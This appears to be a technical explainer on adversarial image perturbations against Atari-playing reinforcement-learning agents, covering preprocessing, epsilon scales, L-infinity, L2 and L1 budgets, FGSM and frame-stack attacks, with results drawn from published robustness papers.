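# Perturbation norms, budgets and iterative steps in adversarial attacks on Atari frames

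## From the game screen to the network's input

An adversarial attack on a game-playing agent makes small, computed changes to the images the agent receives so that it picks worse actions and scores less. The agents here are neural networks that learned to play Atari 2600 games by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with the game's points as the reward. How much an attack lowers the score depends on how the tester measures the size of a change, how large a change the tester allows (the budget), how many computing steps the attack uses to find the change, and how many images it alters. These settings all apply to the array of numbers that enters the network, which looks rather different from the picture on the screen.

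Most of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an emulator that makes dozens of Atari games available to learning programs. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues reviewed how researchers used the ALE and found that test protocols often differed in ways that made direct comparison misleading, a problem that also affects attack results.

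### Preprocessing one screen

The emulator produces 60 pictures a second, each with 210 rows and 160 columns of pixels. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the ALE, each pixel's red, green and blue values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Each picture therefore contains 100,800 numbers.

With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action and the emulator repeats it for four frames before the agent chooses again, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) applies the usual time limit, stopping a game after 27,000 decisions, which is 108,000 emulator frames or 30 minutes of play. An attacker who perturbs "every frame" nearly always perturbs the input to every decision rather than every emulator frame.

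The frame skip is easy to get wrong because recent versions of the ALE games already skip four frames by default. Adding the customary skip-4 wrapper raises the effective skip to 16. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) discloses this setting as a deviation from the standard protocol. An agent trained at a skip of 4 would make fewer than four decisions a second at a skip of 16, and its score could drop even without an attack.

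The preprocessing keeps the last two of the four skipped frames and takes the larger value at each pixel. Games could draw an object on every other frame without the player noticing, because phosphors on 1970s televisions faded slowly. Such an object is missing from half of the individual frames, and taking the maximum over two consecutive frames restores it.

Conversion to grey replaces the three colour values with one. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard formula:

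Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

A pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 becomes 59.8 + 58.7 + 5.7 = 124.2, or 124 after rounding. That paper's pipeline takes the maximum in colour and then converts to grey. The commonly used reference code, Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, takes the maximum of frames that are already grey. The order matters wherever a pixel changes colour between the two frames. If a pixel goes from pure red at 200 to pure blue at 200, taking the maximum in colour gives 82.6 under the formula above, while converting to grey first gives 59.8. The gap of about 23 grey levels (steps on the 0–255 scale) is many times larger than the budgets that testers often allow an attacker. It is safest to run each agent on the pipeline it was trained with.

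The grey picture then shrinks to 84 by 84, or 7,056 pixels. Each new pixel covers 2.5 rows by about 1.9 columns of the old picture, so small bright objects fade into their surroundings. In Venture the player is little more than a dot, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* takes an extra maximum over 2-by-2 blocks before resizing to keep the dot visible. The two pipelines also resize differently, one by interpolating between neighbouring pixels and the other by averaging over the area.

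Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 124 becomes 0.486, and one grey level becomes 1/255, about 0.0039. The Farama wrapper skips this step by default and returns whole numbers, so a perturbation budget can only be interpreted if the tester states the scale.

A single picture does not show which way a ball is moving, so the last step stacks the four most recent preprocessed pictures. This frame stack is the observation, the input the network receives at each decision. It contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers and spans 16 emulator frames, roughly a quarter of a second. Some papers stack fewer pictures or use only one.

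The preprocessing has hardly changed in a decade. Machado and colleagues trace the two-frame maximum and frame stacking to the 2015 work that introduced deep Q-networks, and *JAXtari* (October 2026) lists the same steps, with the same numbers, as standard for pixel-based agents.

### How the network picks an action

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the observation and returns a number, called a Q-value, for each available action. The Q-value estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less, if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The 2015 design has three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, followed by a fully connected layer.

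A policy network returns a probability for each action instead of an estimate of its value. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) is an early method for training one. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) built a network whose shared layers feed two outputs, the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward from the current state. The agent samples its action from these probabilities. The reward estimate helps in training, and an attacker can also use it to choose promising moments to attack.

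Proximal policy optimization (PPO) came a year later. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) kept A3C's network architecture for Atari but changed the training. The PPO objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in a single update. Epsilon is the half-width of this band. Papers on DQN use the same letter for the share of random exploratory moves, and papers on attacks use it for the budget, so "epsilon = 0.2" in a configuration file may have nothing to do with perturbations.

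An attack changes a DQN agent's behaviour only when it gives another action the highest Q-value. If a policy network samples its actions, however, lowering the top action's probability from 90% to 60% already does some damage, even though that action is still the most likely.

### The input gradient and the usual loss

Two independent papers from early 2017 began this line of tests. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents trained by DQN, A3C and TRPO on four games. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked an A3C agent on Pong whose observation was a single 42-by-42 image. Both used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack from research on image classifiers. Kos and Song also tried random noise, and needed far more of it than FGSM noise to do comparable harm.

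Both teams used the same loss, and it is still the usual one: the cross-entropy between the network's output and the action it would have chosen anyway. If p is the probability that the network gives its favourite action on the clean observation, the loss is

J = −log p

and the attacker tries to make it larger. Nobody needs to know the correct move. Huang and colleagues simply assumed that a well-trained agent's favourite is a good one, so that moving away from it should cost points. That is a reasonable bet for a strong agent and a poor one for a weak agent, whose favourite may be a mistake.

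A DQN agent has no probabilities. It chooses the action with the highest Q-value, and for almost every observation a tiny change in the input doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities, only for computing the attack, with a softmax, which raises e to each Q-value and divides by the sum of the results. For example, if three actions have Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the softmax gives 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the loss is 0.60. If a perturbation shifts the first two Q-values to 1.7 and 1.8, the first action's probability falls to 0.42, the loss rises to 0.88, and the agent takes the second action.

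To find such a perturbation, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the 28,224 numbers in the observation. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights to adjust them and lower the loss, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed. The input gradient is an array of the same shape as the observation, with one slope per pixel value. A slope of 0.02 means that raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.0002.

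That is very small, but the input has 28,224 values. Suppose the slopes have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker moves every value by one grey level in whichever direction raises the loss. The total effect is about 28,224 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 1.1, several times the rise that flipped the action in the example above. Random noise of the same size would typically produce a total of around 0.007, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. These calculations assume that the network is approximately linear near the observation. According to Huang and colleagues, this approximation often works because deep networks tend to learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces.

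### What the attacker may change

The attacker in these tests knows the network's structure and all its weights, which researchers call the white-box setting. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a separately trained network and applied them to the target. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less about the target, but it still harmed performance in most games.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy as targets for attacks on reinforcement learning. Perturbing Atari images attacks the observations without altering the game itself. In Pong, for example, the attacker can alter the input array so that the network responds as if the ball were lower than it is. The paddle then moves down while the ball continues on its actual path. The next screen comes from the true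 game, with the paddle now out of place, and the attacker starts again with that screen.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put this into a formal model. Write s for the true state and ν(s) for what the attacker shows the agent. The agent acts on ν(s); the game moves on from s. They require that ν(s) lie in an allowed set B(s) around the truth, and in their Atari experiments the set was

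B(s) = { ŝ : no value in ŝ differs from s by more than epsilon }

with epsilon equal to 1/255, one grey level. Limiting the largest single change in this way is the L-infinity norm; other norms give allowed sets of other shapes. The model also assumes that the attacker looks only at the current state and always answers the same state with the same perturbation. Most gradient attacks fit that description, but an attacker who plans several moves ahead can fit it as well, and may do more damage than one who only tries to change the present action.

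An attack test is uninformative without a budget, as a toy game from Zhang and colleagues shows. The game has three states and two actions, and the right action in each state earns one point. With future points slightly discounted, the best policy earns 100 in total. If the attacker can show any state in place of any other, that policy takes the wrong action every time and earns zero. A policy that ignores what it sees and acts at random earns 50 with or without the attack, so it scores higher than the best policy when the attack is unlimited.

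It is harder to settle how large the budget should be, because researchers limit perturbations for different reasons. Huang and colleagues described the limit as a way to keep changes hard for a human observer to notice. Zhang and colleagues were concerned with sensor error, and wanted the observation to stay meaningful even if it was inaccurate. A few pixels changed from black to white, for example, might be a plausible sensor fault but still be obvious to anyone watching.

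### Four games and their scores

Machado and colleagues define an agent's score as the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode. The clean return is the average score over episodes without an attack, and the attacked return is the average over episodes with one. Four games recur in the attack literature, partly because Zhang and colleagues used them. The last column of the table gives the clean returns of one of their defended agents, a DQN trained to resist perturbations, averaged over 50 episodes.

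| Game | Where points come from | Lowest score | Clean return of a defended DQN in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | One point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, minus one when it passes the agent's | −21 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | One point for each chicken that crosses the road | 0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | Robbing banks while escaping the police | 0 | 1,235.4 |
| RoadRunner | Eating seeds and steel shot, destroying the coyote | 0 | 44,638 |

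Their undefended DQN did as well or better on the first three games, scoring 21.0, 34.0 and 1,308.4. Pong is the only one of the four with a fixed top score, +21. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and stay). An attack can therefore change the chosen action without changing what the paddle does.

RoadRunner scores are much noisier. The defended agent's score had a standard deviation of 7,367 across episodes, so even an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 1,000 points, and small differences between averages could easily be due to chance.

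Training code commonly replaces every reward with −1, 0 or +1. It may also end the episode when the agent loses a life, although RoadRunner gives three lives and BankHeist four. A tester who reuses the training environment without turning off both settings will report a return that is on a different scale from the game score or covers only part of a game.

When measuring an attack's effect, the game's lowest possible score matters as much as its highest. Pong scores range from -21 to 21, so an attack that brings a perfect agent from 21 down to 0 causes a loss of 50% of the full range, and the agent still wins as many points as it loses. Dividing the same loss by the clean return gives 100%. In Freeway, where the lowest score is zero, a fall from 34 to 0 is a 100% loss by either measure.

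## Pixel scale, frame stacking and rounding

An epsilon can be interpreted only if the tester names the array it applies to. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) tested attacks on Atari agents at an epsilon of 0.01 and tried one of the attacks on an image classifier at an epsilon of 10. The Atari pixels ran from 0 to 1, while the largest values in the classifier's images were around 250. In grey levels, the budgets were 2.55 and roughly 10, so the classifier's budget was about four times the Atari budget, even though its epsilon was a thousand times as large.

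### From epsilon to grey levels

For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the conversion is

grey levels = 255 × epsilon

Most Atari papers use this scale. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) set epsilon to 0.004, which they noted is roughly one step of an 8-bit pixel. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, 2020) trained defended agents for a budget of 1/255 and attacked them at up to 5/255. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) attacked Pong and Enduro agents at 0.005 and 0.01.

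| Epsilon (pixels from 0 to 1) | Grey levels | Used on Atari agents by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 | Huang and colleagues |
| 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | Fischer and colleagues |
| 0.005 | 1.275 | Pan and colleagues |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | Pan and colleagues, Tekgul and Marchal |
| 5/255 ≈ 0.0196 | 5 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | Tekgul and Marchal, against defended agents |

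Forgetting the factor of 255 can make an attack far too strong or far too weak. An epsilon of 1, meant as one grey level but applied to a 0–1 array, lets the attacker replace the observation with any picture. An epsilon of 1/255 applied to a 0–255 array allows changes of only 0.004 of a grey level, so almost any agent will look robust. Mixed conventions are still in use. *WMAttack* (2026), a method that searches for attacks on agents with a learned model of their environment, specifies epsilon in pixel units but keeps the attacked images in the normalised range, so the code has to convert between the two.

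Kos and Song did not state their pixel scale, but it very probably ran from 0 to 1. They ran FGSM at 0.001 and 0.005, and found that random noise drawn between 0 and 0.05 severely damaged their Pong agent. On a 0–255 scale, that noise would be at most a twentieth of a grey level, which could hardly hurt an agent trained on 8-bit pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked simulated robots. Their epsilon of 0.075 for a hopping robot applies to normalised sensor readings, not pixels, so converting it to 19 grey levels would be meaningless. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares perturbations on Pong and Chopper Command by their mean squared error, the average of the squared changes. If every pixel changes by epsilon, this error is epsilon squared. An epsilon of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale gives an error of 0.0001, which becomes 6.5 on the 0–255 scale, so a reader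 who assumes the wrong scale is off by a factor of about 65,000.

### Changes smaller than half a grey level

An 8-bit image can store only whole grey levels, so rounding erases any change smaller than half a level, which corresponds to an epsilon of 0.5/255, or about 0.00196. For example, if an attacker with an epsilon of 0.001 raises a pixel from 124 to 124.255, storing the image in 8 bits rounds the value back to 124. The same happens at every other pixel, so the network receives the original image.

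Rounding can push larger changes over the stated budget. At an epsilon of 0.003, a pixel moves by 0.765 grey levels, which rounds up to 1. At 0.01, it moves by 2.55 levels, which rounds up to 3. Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding, so a pixel lowered from 124 to 123.745 becomes 123, while one raised from 124 to 124.255 returns to 124.

The argument also assumes that the clean pixels are whole numbers, but greyscale conversion and resizing produce fractions. If the pipeline keeps the fractions, a shift of 0.255 moves about a quarter of the pixels past a rounding boundary, and storing the image in 8 bits then changes those pixels by a full level.

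In many of Huang and colleagues' tests, an L-infinity attack at 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. To show how small the changes were, they pointed out that the attacked inputs were indistinguishable from the originals after conversion to 8 bits. This also means that converting the inputs to 8 bits anywhere between the attacker and the network would undo the attack.

This is arguably a fault in the threat model. An attacker who alters the screen, a digital video signal or a saved image normally works in 8 bits, and so cannot change a pixel by a quarter of a grey level. The standard Atari wrapper returns whole numbers by default, so an attacker at its output faces the same limit. The attacker would have to write into the array of fractions inside the agent's program, and someone with that much access could probably just change the action. Tekgul and Marchal similarly argued that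 attackers who can rewrite an agent's memory have no need to compute perturbations, because they can destroy the agent's performance by overwriting what it has stored.

One can also see the test as a fair measure of the network alone. The network is a function of real numbers, so it is reasonable to ask how far its input must move before its top-ranked action changes, however small the distance. This fits the attacker that Huang and colleagues defined, who changes the policy's raw input.

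Fischer and colleagues also measured robustness on a continuous scale, using binary search to find the largest epsilon at which they could prove that no allowed change would alter the agent's action. On each of five games, this epsilon averaged at most 0.001 grey levels for an undefended DQN and between 1.1 and 2.0 for an agent trained to be provably robust. The proof can fail even when the action is safe, so the undefended agent's tiny values do not show that attacks of that size exist. An average above 1 also does not guarantee that every state withstands a change of one grey level.

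The result at 0.001 is good evidence that the networks were very sensitive, but it doesn't show what an attacker who can only alter 8-bit images could do. Such an attacker probably doesn't need changes that small. In Fischer and colleagues' tests, a one-step attack at 0.004 reduced an undefended Freeway agent's score from 33 to 0. A single FGSM step of that size moves practically every value by the full 1.02 grey levels, so rounding to 1 would barely alter the perturbation.

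Attacks with several steps are more likely to leave pixels between 8-bit grey levels. The ten-step attack that Zhang and colleagues used typically moves each pixel by a tenth of the budget per step. With a budget of one grey level, a pixel whose gradient changes sign along the way can finish 0.2 or 0.6 of a level from its original value. Rounding then removes some of these changes and enlarges others. A tester who wants to claim an 8-bit attack should round the attacked image, check that it is still within the budget, and give the rounded image to the agent.

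### Clipping to the valid range

Adding a perturbation can push a pixel below black or above white. Clipping moves it back to the nearest valid value:

x′ = min(1, max(0, x + δ))

Here x is the clean value on the 0–1 scale and δ is the change. Clipping never makes a change larger, so the result stays within the L-infinity budget, but it can make the attack weaker. If half the values in an observation are exactly 0 and the attack tries to lower half of those, clipping removes a quarter of all its changes.

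The FGSM formulas in Huang et al. and Fischer et al. do not include clipping, so a literal implementation will sometimes give the network pixel values outside the valid range. *CIVA* (2026), another attack on agents with learned environment models, defines the attacker's problem so that every change must be at most epsilon and the clean observation plus the change must lie between 0 and 255. These bounds also show that *CIVA* measures epsilon on the 0–255 pixel scale.

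### How many numbers the attacker controls

Two papers can use the same epsilon on the same game and still let the attacker change the input by very different amounts, if their agents take inputs of different sizes. Huang et al., Fischer et al., and Tekgul and Marchal all gave their agents the usual stack of four frames. Zhang et al. trained without stacking, as did Oikarinen et al., who started from the undefended DQN that Zhang et al. had released and reported its input size as one frame of 84 by 84 pixels. Kos and Song also used one frame, of 42 by 42 pixels.

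| Paper | Input to the network | Number of values | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4 frames of 84 × 84 | 28,224 | 168 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 4 frames of 84 × 84 | 28,224 | 168 |
| Tekgul and Marchal | 4 frames of 84 × 84 | 28,224 | 168 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 frame of 84 × 84 | 7,056 | 84 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 1 frame of 84 × 84 | 7,056 | 84 |
| Kos and Song | 1 frame of 42 × 42 | 1,764 | 42 |

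A perturbation that moves every value by epsilon has a Euclidean length of epsilon times the square root of the number of values. At an epsilon of 0.01, the length is 1.68 for a stack of four frames, 0.84 for one frame and 0.42 for Kos and Song's small frame. An L2 budget from one set-up is therefore much tighter on a larger input and much looser on a smaller one. An L-infinity budget stays the same across set-ups, but it applies to 16 times as many values in the largest input as in the smallest.

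The number of input values also affects how many queries an attacker needs when they cannot see the network's weights. Pan and colleagues estimated the gradient by slightly raising and then lowering each pixel, querying the network each time. For an 84-by-84 image in a driving simulator, this took 14,112 queries, two per pixel. A stack of four such frames would take 56,448.

### Perturbing the whole stack or only the newest frame

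When an agent sees four frames at once, each frame stays in the stack for four decisions. Write f(t) for the frame that arrives at decision t. An attacker who perturbs the whole stack shows the agent

f(t−3) + a, f(t−2) + b, f(t−1) + c, f(t) + d

and computes a, b, c and d afresh at every decision. The frame f(t) then appears in up to four versions, one for each decision at which the agent sees it. Two versions of the same pixel can differ by twice epsilon, or 5.1 grey levels at an epsilon of 0.01.

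An attacker who perturbs only the newest frame shows the agent

f(t−3) + δ(t−3), f(t−2) + δ(t−2), f(t−1) + δ(t−1), f(t) + δ(t)

and can choose only δ(t) at this decision. The other three perturbations are left over from earlier. After four decisions every frame in the stack carries a perturbation, so the L-infinity size of the total change can be the same as in the whole-stack attack. The difference lies in how much the attacker can adjust: 7,056 values per decision instead of 28,224. The older perturbations may still push the network towards a bad action, or they may partly cancel the new one, since the attacker computed them for different observations.

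A whole-stack attacker could copy any newest-frame attack by adding the same change to a frame each time it appears in the stack. The best possible whole-stack attack is therefore at least as damaging as the best newest-frame attack. This is not guaranteed for attacks that follow the gradient one decision at a time, although the extra freedom should help.

Fischer and colleagues accepted that single-frame attacks fit the setting conceptually, but they attacked whole stacks because their main aim was to evaluate defences and whole-stack attacks were more efficient. That choice is sound for a defence, because a proof that covers every allowed change to the stack also covers the changes made by an attacker who can change only the newest frame. It is less suitable for showing that a real attacker could succeed, because the other three frames are already in the agent's memory when a new one arrives,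 and a whole-stack attacker would have to rewrite them there.

Tekgul and Marchal raised this objection and assumed that their attacker could read the agent's memory but not change it. They used one recorded episode to compute a fixed perturbation in advance, which the attacker then adds to incoming frames. UAP-O adds the same perturbation to every frame, while UAP-S uses a separate one for each of the four positions in the stack. In an ordinary sliding stack, each frame passes through all four positions, so only UAP-O can work without changing frames already in memory. UAP-S works if each observation consists of four new frames, as Tekgul and Marchal describe in their set-up.

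The results come close to comparing the two kinds of attack. The table gives average scores over ten episodes for undefended DQN agents at an epsilon of 0.01. Here, FGSM recomputes the perturbation for the whole frame stack at every decision.

| Game | No attack | FGSM on the whole stack | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

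FGSM was the strongest attack overall, and UAP-S came second in almost every set-up. FGSM can rewrite old frames and adapts to what is happening in the game, while the other two attacks leave old frames alone and add the same pattern throughout. Either difference could explain the gap. A test could separate these effects by running the same gradient attack on the same agent with the same epsilon, once on the whole stack and once on only the newest frame. The table does show that an attacker can ruin an undefended agent's performance at 2.55 grey levels without changing the older frames in its stack.

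The newest-frame attack also fits poorly into the formal model that Zhang and colleagues proposed, in which the attacker always perturbs the same state in the same way. If the state is the clean stack, the agent may see different versions of the same stack, because the perturbations left on older frames depend on frames that have since dropped out. Zhang and colleagues' Atari agents saw one frame at a time, so the two attacks are identical for them.

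The distinction also disappears for agents that keep a running internal summary instead of a stack, which are the targets of both *CIVA* and *WMAttack*. An attacker who can only change incoming images has no old frames to rewrite, but the effect of an earlier perturbation can persist in the summary. *CIVA* also reuses a small set of patterns across frames, because computing a new perturbation for every frame takes a lot of computation and makes the changes flicker. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) had earlier proposed a formal limit on change over time, which keeps each perturbation close to the previous one in addition to the usual epsilon.

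### Budgets on the raw screen

The Atari budgets above apply to preprocessed frames. A tester may instead want to limit changes to the raw colour screen, which is closer to what an attacker outside the agent's program could reach. An L-infinity budget on the raw screen also holds for the preprocessed frame. The grey formula's weights for red, green and blue (0.299, 0.587 and 0.114) are positive and add up to 1, so if no colour value changes by more than epsilon, the grey value doesn't either. Resizing by averaging or linear interpolation also keeps the change within epsilon, because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. The same is true of taking the maximum over two frames, because if neither value changes by more than epsilon, their maximum doesn't either.

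Kos and Song resized the frames before converting them to grey. Both operations are weighted averages, so their order makes no difference apart from rounding. Unlike ordinary averaging, cubic resizing can enlarge a change, because some of its weights are negative. In one common version, a point halfway between two pixels gets the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, so a change can grow by up to a quarter horizontally and again vertically.

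With ordinary averaging, an agent that provably keeps its action under every one-level change to the preprocessed stack also keeps it under every one-level change to the raw screen. However, an attack that works on preprocessed frames may be impossible on the raw screen with the same epsilon.

One reason is that neighbouring pixels share parts of the screen. Each new pixel covers 2.5 raw rows, so two vertically adjacent pixels can cover five rows and share the middle one. Suppose the attack calls for +epsilon in the upper pixel and −epsilon in the lower one. If the attacker raises the top two rows by epsilon, lowers the bottom two by epsilon and leaves the shared row alone, averaging gives changes of only +0.8 and −0.8 epsilon. The full effect would need raw changes of 1.25 epsilon.

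Colour also affects how much an attacker can change the grey value with a given epsilon. If a pixel has red 200, green 0 and blue 0, an attacker can lower its grey value by epsilon on the preprocessed frame. On the raw screen, only the red value can fall because green and blue are already zero, so the grey value drops by at most 0.299 epsilon.

If the pipeline stores its grey frames in 8 bits, rounding erases small changes. If it keeps fractions, raising only the red value by one level raises the grey value by 0.299 of a level, slightly more than the 0.255 in Huang and colleagues' attack. An attacker who can change screen colours only by whole levels could therefore change the network's input by a fraction of a level, but without the free choice at each pixel that their attack assumed.

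The L2 and L1 sizes of a change to the raw screen do not carry over to the preprocessed frame, because preprocessing reduces 100,800 values per screen to 7,056 and how much of a change is lost depends on its pattern. The next table shows three changes, measured in grey levels on the 0–255 scale. The calculations average over the area of each new pixel and leave out rounding and the two-frame maximum. For the change to a single raw pixel, that pixel lies entirely inside one new pixel.

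| Change to the raw screen | Raw L2 | Raw L1 | L2 after preprocessing | L1 after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value up by 1 | 317.5 | 100,800 | 84 | 7,056 |
| One pixel, all three colours up by 100 | 173.2 | 300 | 21 | 21 |
| One pixel, only green up by 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.3 | 12.3 |

The L2 size shrinks to 26% of its raw value in the first row and to 12% in the other two. The L1 size shrinks to 7% in the first two rows and to 12% in the last. A pattern that alternates between raising and lowering neighbouring raw pixels could average out almost completely. The pipeline also discards two of every four raw frames, so changes to those frames count towards an L2 or L1 budget but never reach the network. No single factor converts a raw L2 or L1 budget into a preprocessed one, so a tester who sets such a budget on the raw screen has to run each perturbed screen through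 the pipeline and measure the change that reaches the network.

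## Choosing between L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits

A norm turns the whole array of changes into a single number, and the budget limits that number. Tests on Atari agents use three norms. For a perturbation δ with d values, they are

L-infinity: the largest |δᵢ|

L2: √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

L1: |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|

Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 under all three norms. Changing 100 pixels by 0.05 each gives 0.05 under L-infinity, 0.5 under L2 and 5 under L1. The 100-pixel change is therefore a tenth the size of the one-pixel change under L-infinity, the same size under L2 and ten times the size under L1.

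### The best perturbation under each norm

Near a given observation x, the loss is roughly linear:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

where g is the input gradient. A one-step attacker looks for the perturbation that makes this sum as large as possible within the budget.

Under L-infinity, every pixel has its own allowance of epsilon, and using it on one pixel takes nothing away from the others. The attacker therefore moves every value by the full epsilon, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

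δ = ε sign(g)

Under an L-infinity limit, FGSM changes every pixel by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. To first order, the loss rises by epsilon times the sum of the absolute slopes. Pixels that barely affect the loss change as much as the most influential ones, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and leaving one unchanged wouldn't allow a larger change to another.

Under an L2 limit r, all the changes draw on one budget, and doubling a change uses four times as much of the squared budget. It pays to change steep pixels more than flat ones, but not to spend everything on the steepest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum above can never exceed the length of g times the length of δ, and it reaches that value when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is the scaled gradient,

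δ = r g / ‖g‖₂

which raises the loss by r‖g‖₂.

Under an L1 limit, a change of 0.01 uses the same amount of the budget at every pixel and has the most effect where the slope is steepest. Pixel values are bounded, so the attacker pushes the most influential pixel all the way to black or white, then the next most influential, and so on until the budget runs out. It skips black pixels that it would need to darken. Without bounds, it would use the whole budget on one pixel.

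### One epsilon for three norms

To compare these attacks, Huang and colleagues needed L2 and L1 budgets that matched a given ε. They took a perturbation that changes each of the d input values by ε and used its L2 norm, ε√d, and its L1 norm, εd, as the budgets.

For a stack of four frames (d = 28,224), an epsilon of 0.001 gives an L2 radius of 0.168 and an L1 budget of 28.2. Turning a pixel from black to white uses 1 unit of the L1 budget, so the attacker can flip about 28 pixels, or 0.1% of the input. Turning a mid-grey pixel black or white uses about half a unit, so the attacker can change more of these.

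For a four-pixel image with gradient (4, 2, 2, 1) and epsilon 0.1, this convention gives an L2 radius of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2 and an L1 total of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

| Attack | Perturbation | Rise in the loss | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| L2 | (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| L1 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The L1 attack wins easily, but its perturbation is twice as long in L2 as the other two. Scaling all three to the same size under one norm changes the ranking:

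| Same size for all three attacks | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change of 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| L2 length of 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| L1 total of 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.6 |

The L1 attack ranks last at an L2 length of 0.2. Each attack ranks first when the comparison uses its own norm, because it is by construction the best attack of that size.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) writes FGSM as epsilon times the gradient divided by its p-norm. This formula gives the best perturbation for L2 but not for L-infinity. With p set to infinity, it moves the pixel with the steepest gradient by epsilon and the others by less, so the attack is weaker than FGSM. In the four-pixel example, the loss would rise by 0.63 instead of 0.9.

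For a real observation, each of the three gains under Huang and colleagues' convention equals εd multiplied by a different average of the absolute slopes. For L-infinity it is the ordinary mean, and for L2 it is the root mean square, which gives steep pixels more weight. For L1 it is the mean over the steepest pixels, about 28 of them at an epsilon of 0.001 if each can move the full range. If the slopes followed a bell curve around zero with an average size of 0.01, the loss would rise by 0.28 under L-infinity, 0.35 under L2 and about 1.3 under L1. The differences grow as the gradient concentrates on fewer pixels and disappear if all slopes are equally steep.

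### Why a stronger L1 result is partly built in

Under this convention, every perturbation within the L-infinity budget is also within the L2 budget, and every perturbation within the L2 budget is also within the L1 budget.

To prove the first part, suppose no value changes by more than ε. Each squared change is at most ε², so the d squares add up to at most dε², and the L2 length is at most ε√d.

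For the second part, suppose that the L2 length is at most ε√d. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the absolute changes and a list of d ones gives

|δ₁| + … + |δ_d| ≤ √d × ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ε√d = εd

so the perturbation is within the L1 budget.

An L1 attacker could therefore make any perturbation that an L2 or L-infinity attacker can, so the best possible L1 attack must do at least as much damage, for any network and any game.

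The guarantee doesn't extend to one-step attacks, which aren't optimal. They rely on gradients computed at the clean observation, which may no longer be accurate once a pixel has changed from black to white. The L1 version could have failed for this reason, so we learn something about the networks from its success in practice.

The budgets still differ greatly in L2 length. Flipping 28 pixels gives an L2 length of 5.3, about 31 times the L2 radius of 0.168 at the same epsilon. An L-infinity perturbation with that L2 length could move every value by about 8 grey levels, instead of a quarter of a level. Even one fully flipped pixel has the same L2 length as moving every value in the stack by 1.5 grey levels.

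### The experiment on four games

Huang and colleagues ran the three attacks on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents for each game with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, which controls how far each update moves the policy), using the same network architecture for all three algorithms. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and kept up to three that performed within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations, including A3C on Seaquest, had only one such network. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

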